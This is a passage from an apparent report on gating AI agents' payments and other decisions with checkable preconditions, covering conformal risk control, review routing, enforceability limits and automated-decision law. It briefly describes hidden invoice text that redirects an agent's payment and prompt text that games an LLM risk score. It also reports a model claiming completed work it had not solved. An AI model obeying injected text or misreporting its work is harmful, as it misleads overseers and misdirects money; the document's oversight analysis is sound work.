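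Other organizations start from an error rate that they are willing to accept. *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, sets a threshold from past cases whose outcomes are known, called calibration cases. Applied to payments, it counts a loss of 1 when a bad payment goes out unreviewed and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only reduce the loss, which is a condition of the proof. With *n* calibration payments and an acceptable rate *α*, the organization picks the lowest threshold *τ* for which

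$$\frac{(\text{bad calibration payments that } \tau \text{ would release}) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The probability that the next payment is both bad and released is then at most *α*. With 2,000 calibration payments and an *α* of 0.5%, the threshold may release at most nine bad ones, since (9 + 1)/2,001 is just under 0.5% and (10 + 1)/2,001 is above it. The method works with any score, but a poor one may force the organization to review nearly everything.

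The guarantee has three limitations. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the probability is an average over possible sets of calibration cases as well as over new payments, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold that is too loose. The rate is also a share of all payments, not only those released, so an *α* of 0.5% allows 50 bad payments in 10,000, which is 0.625% of the 8,000 released. If ordinary reviewers labelled the calibration payments, the method treats every fraud they missed as a good payment.

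Most importantly, the proof requires *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Exchangeability fails if a fraud scheme starts in June and the calibration payments come from May. It can also fail when the organization updates the agent or takes on a new kind of supplier.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested conformal thresholds on data that differed from the calibration data, using six openly available models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. Kotte first split the data by its original order to imitate change over time. Fixed thresholds missed their error target in 15 of 25 settings, and a version that adjusted the threshold as results came in missed it in one. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, both versions failed in 14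 of 16 cases.

Those 16 cases were unusually hard, because the models were wrong at least 40% of the time and the target was 10%. Kotte shows that if the overall error rate is *μ* and each error counts as 1, any method that meets a target *α* for the released cases must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of all cases. At an error rate of 40% and a target of 10%, that is a third. For payments, with 1% bad and a target of 0.1%, it is only about 90 payments in 10,000. The organization has plenty of capacity for that, so its difficulty is finding the right 90.

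Some newer methods don't need exchangeability. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) compared ten methods, partly on streams of cases designed to defeat them. Only the paper's own method, which updates its evidence after every decision, kept errors under control throughout every stream while still releasing decisions. But it relies on a program that can check each output, such as a rule-based check of drug doses. If an organization can run such a program before the decision takes effect, it could make passing the check a precondition and block failures directly.

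A low average error rate can also hide frequent errors in the most dangerous cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) opens with an agent that reads an invoice in which hidden text redirects the money to a new account. A payment request has several fields, and most are less dangerous than the account number. If one type of field makes up a proportion *p* of all fields, an average error limit of *α* guarantees only that the error rate for that type is at most *α*/*p*. In the paper's tests, about 12% of fields determined where an action goes, so a 1% average limit could allow errors in about 8% of them. In one benchmark with a 10% limit, the overall error rate was 2.9%, but the system let through every attacked field of this type.

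Rahman and colleagues respond by giving each type of field its own threshold and error limit. Each type then needs enough examples, because with *n* examples the method can't guarantee an error rate below 1/(*n* + 1). Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in each calibration set, far too few for a 1% limit. A precondition suits bank accounts better, because a program can look up the account in the register, and nobody has to collect hundreds of examples of fraud first.

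### The same 2,000 reviews under each rule

Suppose 8,000 payments satisfy the precondition and 2,000 fail it, so that every rule uses the same amount of review. Suppose also that only ten of the 100 bad payments satisfy the precondition.

| Rule | What it needs to know | Share of bad payments reviewed | Escaped errors, *r* = 70% | Escaped errors, *r* = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Which payments exist | 0.2 | 86 | 97 |
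| Risk tier by amount | How much a mistake would cost | 0.5 | 65 | 93 |
| Confidence threshold | Which decisions are likely to be wrong | 0.6 | 58 | 92 |
| Precondition | What bad payments fail to satisfy, and records that show it | 0.9 | 37 | 88 |

Only the 0.2 follows from how the rule works. The other three shares are assumptions, and changing them can change the ranking. The precondition beats the confidence threshold only if fewer than 40 bad payments satisfy it. If half the bad payments were duplicate invoices and the license still had only its original four conditions, it would admit all the duplicates, and at least 65 errors would escape. An organization can roughly estimate its own share by running the conditions on past payments known to be bad, though the test will leave out undiscovered frauds.

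Better routing prevents more errors when reviewers are good at catching them. With a 70% catch rate, replacing random sampling with the precondition prevents 49 escaped errors, compared with about ten at a 13.6% catch rate. Similarly, raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 70% prevents 11 more escaped errors under random sampling, but 51 more under the precondition. An organization with poor reviewers and poor routing may therefore see little benefit if it improves only one of them.

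The organization could also refuse the 2,000 payments that fail the precondition. Only the ten bad payments that satisfy it would then escape, whatever the reviewers' catch rate, but the organization would also block 1,910 good payments. Compared with review at a 70% catch rate, refusal prevents 27 more escaped errors and blocks about 71 good payments for each one. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, it blocks about 25 good payments for each additional error prevented. Refusal makes more sense if suppliers can easily correct a missing record and resubmit than if a late payment stops a delivery.

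Counting errors also understates the value of risk tiers, which are meant to prevent the most expensive ones. Suppose that the 50 bad payments among the 2,000 largest average 4,000 each and the other 50 average 400. Under the tier, reviewers with a 70% catch rate miss 15 of the large bad payments and never see the 50 small ones, for a loss of 80,000. If the precondition works equally well on large and small payments, the 37 errors it lets through average 2,200 each, for a loss of about 81,000. The tier therefore loses slightly less money, even though it misses 65 bad payments rather than 37. Before comparing the rules, an organization should decide whether it cares more about the number of errors or the money lost. Money is mostly what matters with a wrongly paid invoice, but a wrongly denied benefit may matter a great deal even if the sum is small.

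The precondition also has a practical disadvantage, because the organization can't choose how many payments to review, as it can with the other rules. The number that fail depends on the payments. In the month described earlier, 3,000 failed. If reviewers can read only 2,000, the remaining 1,000 have to wait or be refused. Releasing them unread would break the rule, and rushing through all 3,000 would probably lower the catch rate.

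### When someone knows the rule

Some bad payments are accidents, such as duplicate invoices, and others are frauds. Only the frauds change when the person responsible learns how the organization selects payments for review. Suppose that 40 of the 100 bad payments are frauds, and that the selection rule catches frauds and accidents equally well before the fraudsters learn it.

Under random sampling, knowing the rule doesn't help the fraudster. The share stays at 0.2 as long as the organization draws the sample after the fraudster has committed to the payment.

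A tier based on invoice amount is easy to avoid, because a fraudster can keep each invoice below the cut-off or split a large invoice into several small ones. If all the frauds avoid review and their number stays the same, the share falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and escaped errors rise from 65 to 79. Splitting invoices would increase escaped errors further.

The effect on a confidence threshold depends on how easily a fraudster can influence the score. A fraudster who can test different wordings might find one that gives an invoice a high score. If every fraud scores above the threshold, the share falls from 0.6 to 0.36, and 75 errors escape. AWS warns of a similar problem when a language model assigns the risk tier, because text in the request could cause the model to rate the action as low-risk. Its guide recommends using fixed program logic for the final decision.

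A fraudster has to make a precondition true or corrupt the evidence to get past it. A fraudster who knows the 30-day rule can change a supplier's account and wait 31 days, though the real supplier may notice. Matching an invoice to an order and a delivery may require help from someone inside the organization. If half of the 36 frauds that would have failed the precondition now satisfy it, the share of errors that fail it drops from 0.9 to 0.72 and 50 errors escape. If all 36 satisfy it, the share drops to 0.54 and 62 escape.

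These numbers would be worse if none of the bad payments were accidents. If all 100 were frauds and every fraudster could avoid review, the tier, the threshold and the precondition would each let all 100 through, while random sampling would still stop 14. So the precondition's advantage depends on how hard its conditions are to fake, and an organization shouldn't rely on keeping them secret.

### Using the rules together

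The rules serve different purposes, and an organization can use all of them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an order for combining fixed rules with human review. The system first blocks anything that matches a "deny" rule, then allows anything that matches an "allow" rule, and sends the rest to a person. For payments, a list of banned payees could be the deny rule and the license the allow rule. The system would then block a payment to a banned payee even if the payment met every condition of the license.

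Risk tiers can determine which decisions are eligible for a license. The payment license already uses a risk tier, since its cap excludes payments above 5,000. AWS describes a related approach, where a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once and later operations that match it proceed without approval. AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and either excluding higher-risk operations or regularly reconfirming their approval.

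Confidence scores can be used to order the review queue. When 3,000 payments fail the precondition and there is time to read only 2,000, reviewers can start with the lowest-scoring payments while the rest wait. Scores can also be used to add suspicious licensed payments to the queue, as in the control protocols described earlier.

Random sampling should cover the licensed payments too, because the other reviews may never reach them. Suppose the department uses 200 of its 2,000 reviews for a random sample of the 8,000 licensed payments and lets 200 stopped payments wait until the next month. If ten of the 8,000 are bad, the sample will contain none of them about 78% of the time, so it will stop very few errors, and finding none in one month is weak evidence of how many there are. A useful estimate needs a larger sample or several months of results. But if the number of bad payments rose to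 400, because a fraudster had found a way to satisfy the conditions or a register had stopped updating, the sample would contain ten on average, and reviewers who caught 70% of them would find about seven.

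## Deciding which decisions a checkable property can license

In the comparison above, the precondition let through the fewest errors because 90 of the 100 bad payments failed it. For many kinds of decision, no checkable condition works so well. Before writing a license, an organization can ask four questions about the kind of decision it has in mind:

1. Can a program check the property from facts that the deciding model doesn't control?
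2. If the property holds, does that rule out the harm, or only make it less likely?
3. Can the organization undo the action?
4. How many ordinary cases would pass?

If the answer to the first question is no, the organization shouldn't use a license, because the model could license its own decisions. One way to answer the second is to look for ordinary cases in which the property holds and the harm happens anyway. If such cases are easy to think of, the property is only correlated with safety. It may still be useful for ordering a review queue, but it shouldn't be enough to let a decision skip review. The answer to the third question determines how much harm a false license would do, and so how weak a condition the organization can tolerate. The answer to the fourth determines whether the license would save enough review to be worth building.

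### Properties of the action, the input, the result and the system

Properties of the action, such as its amount and recipient, are usually the easiest to check. The agent gains nothing by misstating the amount of a payment, because the gate pays the amount stated. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) use only the name of the tool, the details of the request and the current state of the database, and never call a model. They aren't strict enough for a license, though, because the action goes ahead if a gate crashes.

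Some checkable properties belong to the input, such as whether a form is complete and whether its values are in the expected range. Checking these can keep a model away from cases it wasn't built for, though a complete form can still contain false information. If the agent filled in the form itself, for example by copying figures from a scanned invoice, then checking those figures means checking the agent's own work. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) avoids this by taking facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages.

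A property of the result might be that a program passes its tests or that a proof passes a proof checker. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes tests as relatively strong signals for code. An organization can use such a property as a precondition only if the result exists before the decision takes effect. A team can test a code change before merging it, but can't observe the result of a payment before sending the money. The agent's own report that it has finished can't replace a check of the result. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a model that submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external check. Jarmak also warns that tests can pass without exercising the behavior that matters.

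The system's properties include its version and track record. A track record is only correlated with the safety of the next decision. Five thousand correct payments to long-established accounts are weak evidence about a payment to an account that changed nine days ago.

### Harms that a gate can prevent

Even with perfect evidence, a gate can enforce only certain requirements. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. They can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. Let Γ be the set of acceptable histories, *σ* a history, and *σ*[..*i*] its first *i* steps. Γ is a safety property if

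$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

With a safety property, every unacceptable history reaches a point after which no continuation *τ* could make it acceptable. "Never pay an unregistered account" is a safety property because the first such payment permanently breaks the rule, and a gate can stop that payment. "Eventually pay every supplier" is not a safety property, because a supplier who is still waiting could always be paid later.

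Schneider describes a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block the seller's other actions until the service is delivered, but it can't make the seller act. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, since missing a deadline is a definite event. A monitor still can't enforce it, because it can't stop time from passing. Similarly, a payment gate can't guarantee that suppliers receive their money within 30 days, and it may cause delays by blocking payments. The organization needs a separate alarm for overdue invoices.

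*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this analysis to gates that check agents' actions. One enforceable rule is a daily limit on payments to each recipient. If the agent has already sent a recipient *s* today, the gate allows a further payment of *v* only if *s* + *v* is within the limit. The gate needs a record of earlier payments and a clock that the agent can't change. No such gate can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't reverse a payment that has gone out, and blocking payments in advance would also block those that would have been confirmed.

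Often the organization can require the confirmation first instead. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, similarly advises wording a requirement so that an existing record shows it has been met. The payment license does this by requiring a delivery record.

A safety property can still be a poor basis for a license if recognizing a violation takes judgment. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. A program can check the recipient against a list, but deciding whether the text contains personal information requires a fallible judge. Gates that rely on such judges can also block too much. In one of Ray's tests, a gate run by a small model cut successful attacks from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent's task success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

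### Requirements that no single case can show

Some requirements concern many cases together. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) distinguish a property of individual histories from a *hyperproperty*, which is a property of the whole set of histories a system can produce. One example is a limit on average response time across all runs. A slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast, so nobody can tell from that run alone whether the system meets the limit. Another is the requirement that secret commands have no effect on what ordinary users see. To test this, someone has to compare runs with and without the secret commands.

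Equal treatment in lending works the same way. Suppose a lender refuses 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 15 of 100 from another. Every refusal may cite a real shortage of income, and the difference may have a fair explanation, but nobody can find the difference or judge the explanation by reading one file.

A gate can sometimes check a narrower requirement. It could run the lending model twice, changing only the applicant's recorded sex, and license the decision only if the answer stayed the same. That catches direct use of recorded sex but misses indirect use through, say, occupation. The gate could also track all the lender's decisions and stop any refusal that widened the gap in refusal rates between groups beyond a limit. But then whether an applicant got a human reviewer would depend partly on who had applied earlier. It is more sensible to audit refusal rates separately and suspend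 the license if they look wrong.

### Arbitrary programs and particular cases

Other requirements concern everything a program might ever do. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide whether a program's output has a given property, unless every program's output has it or none does. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies this result to AI governance, giving "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of an undecidable property.

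Pérez-Acle illustrates the difficulty with a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. Running the program for a million steps revealed nothing wrong. A method that could judge the safety of every program would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other question that can be encoded this way.

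A gate can enforce a refund limit despite Rice's theorem because it only has to check numbers and names. It adds each proposed refund to the total so far and blocks the refund if the sum exceeds the limit. If every refund has to pass the gate, the agent stays within its limit, even though nobody has proved anything about the agent.

The theorem matters more when the proposed action is a program, such as a script or a software update. One option is to require a proof for each case. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel agent with a budget of 2,000 euros that must prove, before each booking, that its spending will stay within budget once fees are included. The gate only checks the proof, so it can enforce requirements that no general method can decide.

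This avoids only part of the limit, because the agent may fail to find a proof for a safe action. Pérez-Acle shows that some failures of this kind are unavoidable. For any set of checkable rules that never certifies an unsafe program, someone can write a program that searches for its own certificate and misbehaves only if it finds one. If the rules certified this program, it would find the certificate and misbehave, so they can't certify it. The program therefore never misbehaves, which makes it a safe program that the rules can't certify.

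Programs that defeat a checker are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each one for 128 steps exposed all the programs known to be unsafe. But when Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat particular checkers, only the checker that ran the program for its full time limit was right about them. Rice's theorem is therefore a bigger concern with a software package from a stranger than with a routine script.

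### Licensing a decision or licensing an agent

A payment license applies to one payment at a time. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead proposes certifying whole agents. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the lowest level, the operator directs all the work. At the highest, the observer can only watch and use an emergency stop. An *autonomy certificate* would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings.

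To get a certificate, a developer would submit the agent to an outside body with an evidence-backed argument that the agent stays at or below a stated level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would need to renew the certificate after changing the model or giving the agent a new tool.

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's autonomy by the least help it needs to reach a chosen success rate. If that rate were 95%, an agent could reach the top level while failing one task in 20. An autonomy certificate can help an organization decide which agents to use, but it can't establish that the account on today's invoice is the supplier's. An approver-level agent also has to recognize which actions are important enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues list how to do this reliably as an open question, but with a payment gate the agent doesn't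 make that choice.

The two approaches also differ when the organization replaces its payment agent with a newer model. The certificate lapses, but the four payment conditions mean the same as before. Coverage and the number of false licenses may still change, because the new agent may propose different payments.

Jarmak's approach falls between the two. An organization widens an agent's authority one step at a time within each class of actions. Evidence from one class doesn't count toward another, so a good record with supplier payments would not earn an agent the right to issue refunds. Some actions always need approval.

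### Six decisions

The four questions give different answers for different kinds of decision:

| Decision | What a program could check | Harm that could remain | Reversible? | Suitability for a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment | Account, order, delivery, amount | Paying for goods nobody needed | Rarely | Good for most cases |
| Dependency update (a new version of outside code that a product uses) | Publisher, version, age of release, test results | Hidden malicious code | The update is, but a leak of secrets isn't | Good for minor updates in a sandbox |
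| Prescription renewal | Same drug and dose, recent test results, no recorded conflict with other drugs | A change in health that isn't on record | Partly | Good for stable, lower-risk treatments |
| Loan refusal | Failure to meet a fixed rule, such as a minimum age | Unequal treatment, or a rule that is itself unfair | Partly, since the applicant may lose a purchase | Limited to fixed rules |
| Medical diagnosis | Complete records, usable images | A wrong diagnosis | Depends on the treatment that follows | Poor |
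| Hiring choice | Required qualifications | Passing over a better candidate, or unequal treatment | Rarely | Poor |

The first three are better candidates mainly because a person has already made the hardest judgment. A manager decided that the company needed the crates, a developer chose the software package, and a doctor decided that the patient should take the drug. The program only has to confirm that the new decision stays within the earlier one and that nothing relevant on record has changed. This is partly why automated prescription renewals, which Utah has piloted, are more plausible than automated first prescriptions.

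The earlier judgment is least reliable for dependency updates, because the new version contains code that the developer has never seen. Passing the tests doesn't rule out malicious code, which may do nothing until the tests are over. A sandbox without network access or passwords prevents more harm, but only while the code stays inside it. Once the updated product runs elsewhere, the organization relies on the dependency's publisher.

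A loan refusal usually depends on a prediction that the applicant won't repay, and no record can confirm that prediction in advance. A program can confirm that an applicant is below the minimum age, so a lender could let refusals on that ground skip human review where the law permits automated refusals. Approvals may be easier to exempt from review, because the lender can limit its loss by capping the loan amount.

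In diagnosis and hiring, the property that would rule out the harm is that the judgment is correct. A clear image makes a correct diagnosis more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Organizations can still let AI take some related steps without review. A clinic could let a system order a low-risk repeat scan when an image fails a sharpness test. An employer could let a system invite every applicant with the required qualifications to an interview, and leave the choice among them to people.

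### When what matters most can't be checked

The strongest objection to licenses is that a program often can't check what matters most, such as whether a purchase was sensible or whether a patient seems worse. The organization may automate the clerical part of a decision and neglect the part that needed a person.

One reply is that a license needs to cover only part of the work. Pérez-Acle gives this a precise form. Let *P* be the set of cases that are safe to admit, *O* the cases that the gate is obliged to admit, and *A* the cases that it does admit. The gate does its job if

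$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

so it can leave out any safe case that it isn't obliged to admit. An organization that can send everything else to people needn't oblige the gate to admit anything. *O* can then be empty, and the remaining question is whether *A* is large enough to be useful. Simple conditions may cover less as the cases become more complex. In Pérez-Acle's exhaustive test of small model systems, the simplest safety check admitted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

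Even with partial coverage, the condition *A* ⊆ *P* must still hold for the cases the gate admits. If 1% of purchases are wasteful, whether or not their records match, the gate will admit 70 wasteful payments among the 7,000 it licenses, and human review of the other 3,000 will not catch them.

Recording the judgment as a fact doesn't help much either. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties to a contract appoint an "expert", such as a fixed model with a fixed prompt, to rate how suitable a hotel is. A program can then confirm that the rating is at least 7 out of 10. But this confirms only what the expert decided, so the arrangement is still AI review with a threshold check added.

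Whether the objection defeats a license depends on what reviewers catch now. A clerk with three minutes for each payment is unlikely to discover that a warehouse didn't need 400 crates, so letting the payment skip review loses little protection against waste. The organization would do better to check the purchase when a manager places the order. A pharmacist who talks to patients before renewing their prescriptions may notice new symptoms that appear in no record. If those conversations regularly lead the pharmacist to stop a renewal, the organization should keep them, even when every recorded condition holds.

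## Checking what the law allows and who answers for errors

The law may require human review even for a kind of decision that does well on all four questions. Most rules on automated decisions protect individuals, so they rarely affect supplier payments. A packaging company has no rights under data protection law, but a self-employed designer whose fee goes through the same gate does. The rules matter far more for loans, benefits, jobs, medical care and taxes.

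### When a decision may involve no person

The EU's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. There are three exceptions:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
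2. EU or national law authorizes the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

An organization that relies on a contract or consent must also let people give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. On that reading, a lender needs an exception before its license takes effect. The contract exception applies only if automation is "necessary". Saving money is unlikely to meet that test, but a large volume of cases may. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need a fully automated first sift.

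The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, an organization there may generally make a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

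The UK rules remain stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. A fully automated decision that uses such data needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and if it relies on public interest, it must also be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law. A British lender could therefore let an AI refuse loans based on income records without human review if it provided the safeguards, but a British clinic would also have to meet these conditions before letting an AI renew prescriptions without review.

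### Whether designing and auditing a gate counts as oversight

An organization might argue that a licensed decision isn't solely automated, because a person wrote the conditions and audits the results. The argument has some merit, since the people who chose the four payment conditions have more influence over the month's payments than a clerk who approves each one without reading it.

The wording of the law weighs against counting the design of a gate as human involvement. The UK test is whether there was meaningful human involvement "in the taking of the decision", and someone who wrote a rule in January took no part in refusing a particular applicant in May. Helbing similarly argues that the GDPR requires a person with real authority to actually intervene, not just be able to. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, warns that human review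 must be more than a token gesture. But even if a clerk's unread approvals don't count as involvement, that doesn't show that designing a gate does. It is safer to assume that licensed decisions are solely automated under both laws.

Sending cases that fail the check to a person doesn't always stop the decisions from counting as automated. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. If a reviewer refuses every loan that fails the check without considering anything else, a court might treat those refusals as automated too.

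Ministers could change the UK position without a new Act, because they can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful human involvement. The existing Act also has a looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if nobody has an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A gate that held each decision for an hour so that an officer could stop it might pass that test even if the officer rarely looked, but it would probably fail the general test.

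Article 14 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk AI includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, rank job applicants or determine eligibility for public benefits. Depending on the risk, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed fields such as lending and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

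A license fits Article 14 better than it fits Article 22, because Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Lawmakers added that requirement for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which suggests they didn't intend it everywhere. But overseers must be able to override or reverse an output in a particular situation, and an auditor who reads a sample at the end of the month can't do that once a decision has caused harm. Writing the license's conditions before launch doesn't count as oversight during use either.

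A license could plausibly satisfy Article 14 if someone monitors the gate as it runs, can suspend it at once and can reverse its decisions or hold them back. Careful design and an annual audit probably wouldn't be enough. A system that satisfies Article 14 would still need an exception under Article 22 if its decisions significantly affected people.

### Germany's automatic tax assessments

German tax offices already decide some cases without human review. Section 155(4) of the tax code, the *Abgabenordnung* (English translation published by juris), allows fully automated assessments unless something about a case calls for an official to handle it. The second GDPR exception covers these decisions because a national law authorizes them.

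A program called a risk management system looks for reasons to have an official check a tax return. According to a 2020 audit, Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, it flags returns with, for example, types of income or expenses the taxpayer has not declared before, or figures very different from last year's. If it finds nothing to check, the office can issue the assessment without an official seeing the return. The form must also have a field where taxpayers can explain why an official should look at their case, and filling it in makes that review mandatory. A payment gate could give suppliers a similar way to request human review.

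Section 88(5) sets minimum requirements for the system. Officials must review the flagged cases and be able to select others themselves. The system must also select enough cases at random for comprehensive review, and the authorities must regularly check that it meets its aims. Random selection is particularly important here because the filter checks for known signs of trouble. A tax return passes if no rule flags it, unlike a payment, which must meet four conditions to pass the gate. A new kind of error in a return therefore gets through the filter until somebody writes a rule for it.

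The code also forbids publishing the system's details if this could undermine lawful and consistent taxation. Secrecy makes the flags harder to avoid, but it also makes bad rules harder for outsiders to find. The random draw still gives some protection if the rules leak.

Germany fully automates a small but growing share of its income tax assessments. The share rose from 12.9% in 2022 to 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024, according to government figures in the Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). Paper forms can't explain most of the rest, since taxpayers filed 81.1% of income tax returns electronically in 2024. In the state of Baden-Württemberg, the finance ministry's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025) gives a rate of 15.93% of 4.69 million cases. The rate there reached 18% in 2025, according to the Landtag's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026).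 In the same document, the finance ministry explains that the filter uses no AI, so the German system is a precedent for letting a checked case skip review, but not for trusting a model's decision.

The random checks have not worked as well as the law intended. Rhineland-Palatinate's auditors examined 488 randomly selected assessments that officials had processed, and found defects in 293 of them, or 60%. The tax offices had set the tax too low by a net of more than 175,000 euros. Officials had tried to establish the facts in only about one in five cases, and they checked the randomly selected cases no more thoroughly than those where they only had to follow up specific flags. The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of these cases before new training, and that results were already improving. But the auditors pointed out that their counterparts in Bavaria and Berlin had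 found the same problem.

These defects also weaken the evidence about the automated cases. The working groups that adjust the filter rely mostly on results from the random sample, so an error that officials miss in that sample may never lead to a new rule. The sample was also small. Rhineland-Palatinate lowered the required share of randomly chosen cases from 3% to 2%, the rate in the other states.

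Outside taxation, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Kube (2021), in *Steuer 4.0*, treats section 35a as the parallel to the tax provision and notes that tax law suits algorithms because so much of it concerns numbers. Whether a decision involves discretion or judgment is a useful test even where German law doesn't apply. If officials could reasonably reach different decisions on the same facts, checking the facts can't settle which one is right.

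### Checks before an order reaches an exchange

US securities law requires automated checks in a market where orders come too fast for a person to read each one. The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, says brokers with direct access to an exchange must have risk controls that run automatically before each trade, as JD Supra reported at the time.

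According to the SEC, the controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear to be erroneous, or break rules that a broker must satisfy before placing an order. Surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after each trade. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the controls, with limited exceptions. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports the SEC's estimate that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours and $20,500 in outside costs a year on compliance. Each broker's chief executive must certify compliance annually.

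Brokers' checks on trading orders have some of the same problems as a payment gate. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, recommends training traders on when to release an order stopped by a "soft block", which a person may lift. It also recommends checking that temporary increases in credit limits return to normal on time. The failures FINRA lists include leaving some types of order out of the checks and setting unreasonable limits. A payment gate would have the same weaknesses if it exempted urgent invoices or kept a cap raised after one large purchase.

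*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a gate that admits an AI trading agent's order only if a proof checker confirms that it obeys the firm's rules. Rashie argues that this directly satisfies the market access rule, while a filter based on a language model could not, because a filter that might miss something isn't under the broker's exclusive control. That seems to stretch "exclusive control", which concerns who controls the safeguards rather than how often they err. The rule also requires the firm's limits to be reasonable, and a proof that an order is below a limit doesn't establish that.

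Requiring a gate by law doesn't ensure that firms build a good one. The rule had been in force for a year when, in August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes, by Rashie's figures. The rule therefore predates the loss, though Rashie cites the loss as a reason for it. In 2013 Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle SEC charges that its safeguards were inadequate.

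### Approvals without a person, refusals with one

Some rules let a program approve a request but not refuse it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from using AI or other software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The ban doesn't mention approvals, so it appears to allow automated ones, but the law also allows only licensed clinicians to determine medical necessity.

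Canada's immigration department applies a similar asymmetry to visitor visas. Its software sorts applications and can automatically find that a routine applicant is eligible. An officer still checks for grounds to bar that applicant, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. The software can't refuse an application or recommend refusal, and officers assess the more complex applications in full.

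Requiring a person to review refusals protects applicants, who are usually the ones harmed by a wrong refusal. A patient denied treatment may not have the time or knowledge to appeal, while the insurer saves money. If a program could refuse claims on its own, the insurer could make thousands of these errors at little expense. When a program wrongly approves a claim, the insurer usually pays, so it has good reason to fix the program.

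The UK's 2025 Act has a version of this asymmetry. Its general rules cover any solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, whether good or bad for the person. Its law enforcement rules cover only adverse effects, so a police force could automate a decision in someone's favor without providing the same safeguards.

The asymmetry works badly when a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal. A loan that the lender should have refused can ruin a borrower, and a renewed prescription for a drug that is no longer safe can harm a patient. In Utah, an AI agent can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs under a waiver of state rules. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, so even a correct renewal may mean a patient misses some preventive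 care. With supplier payments, nearly all the serious harm comes from approvals.

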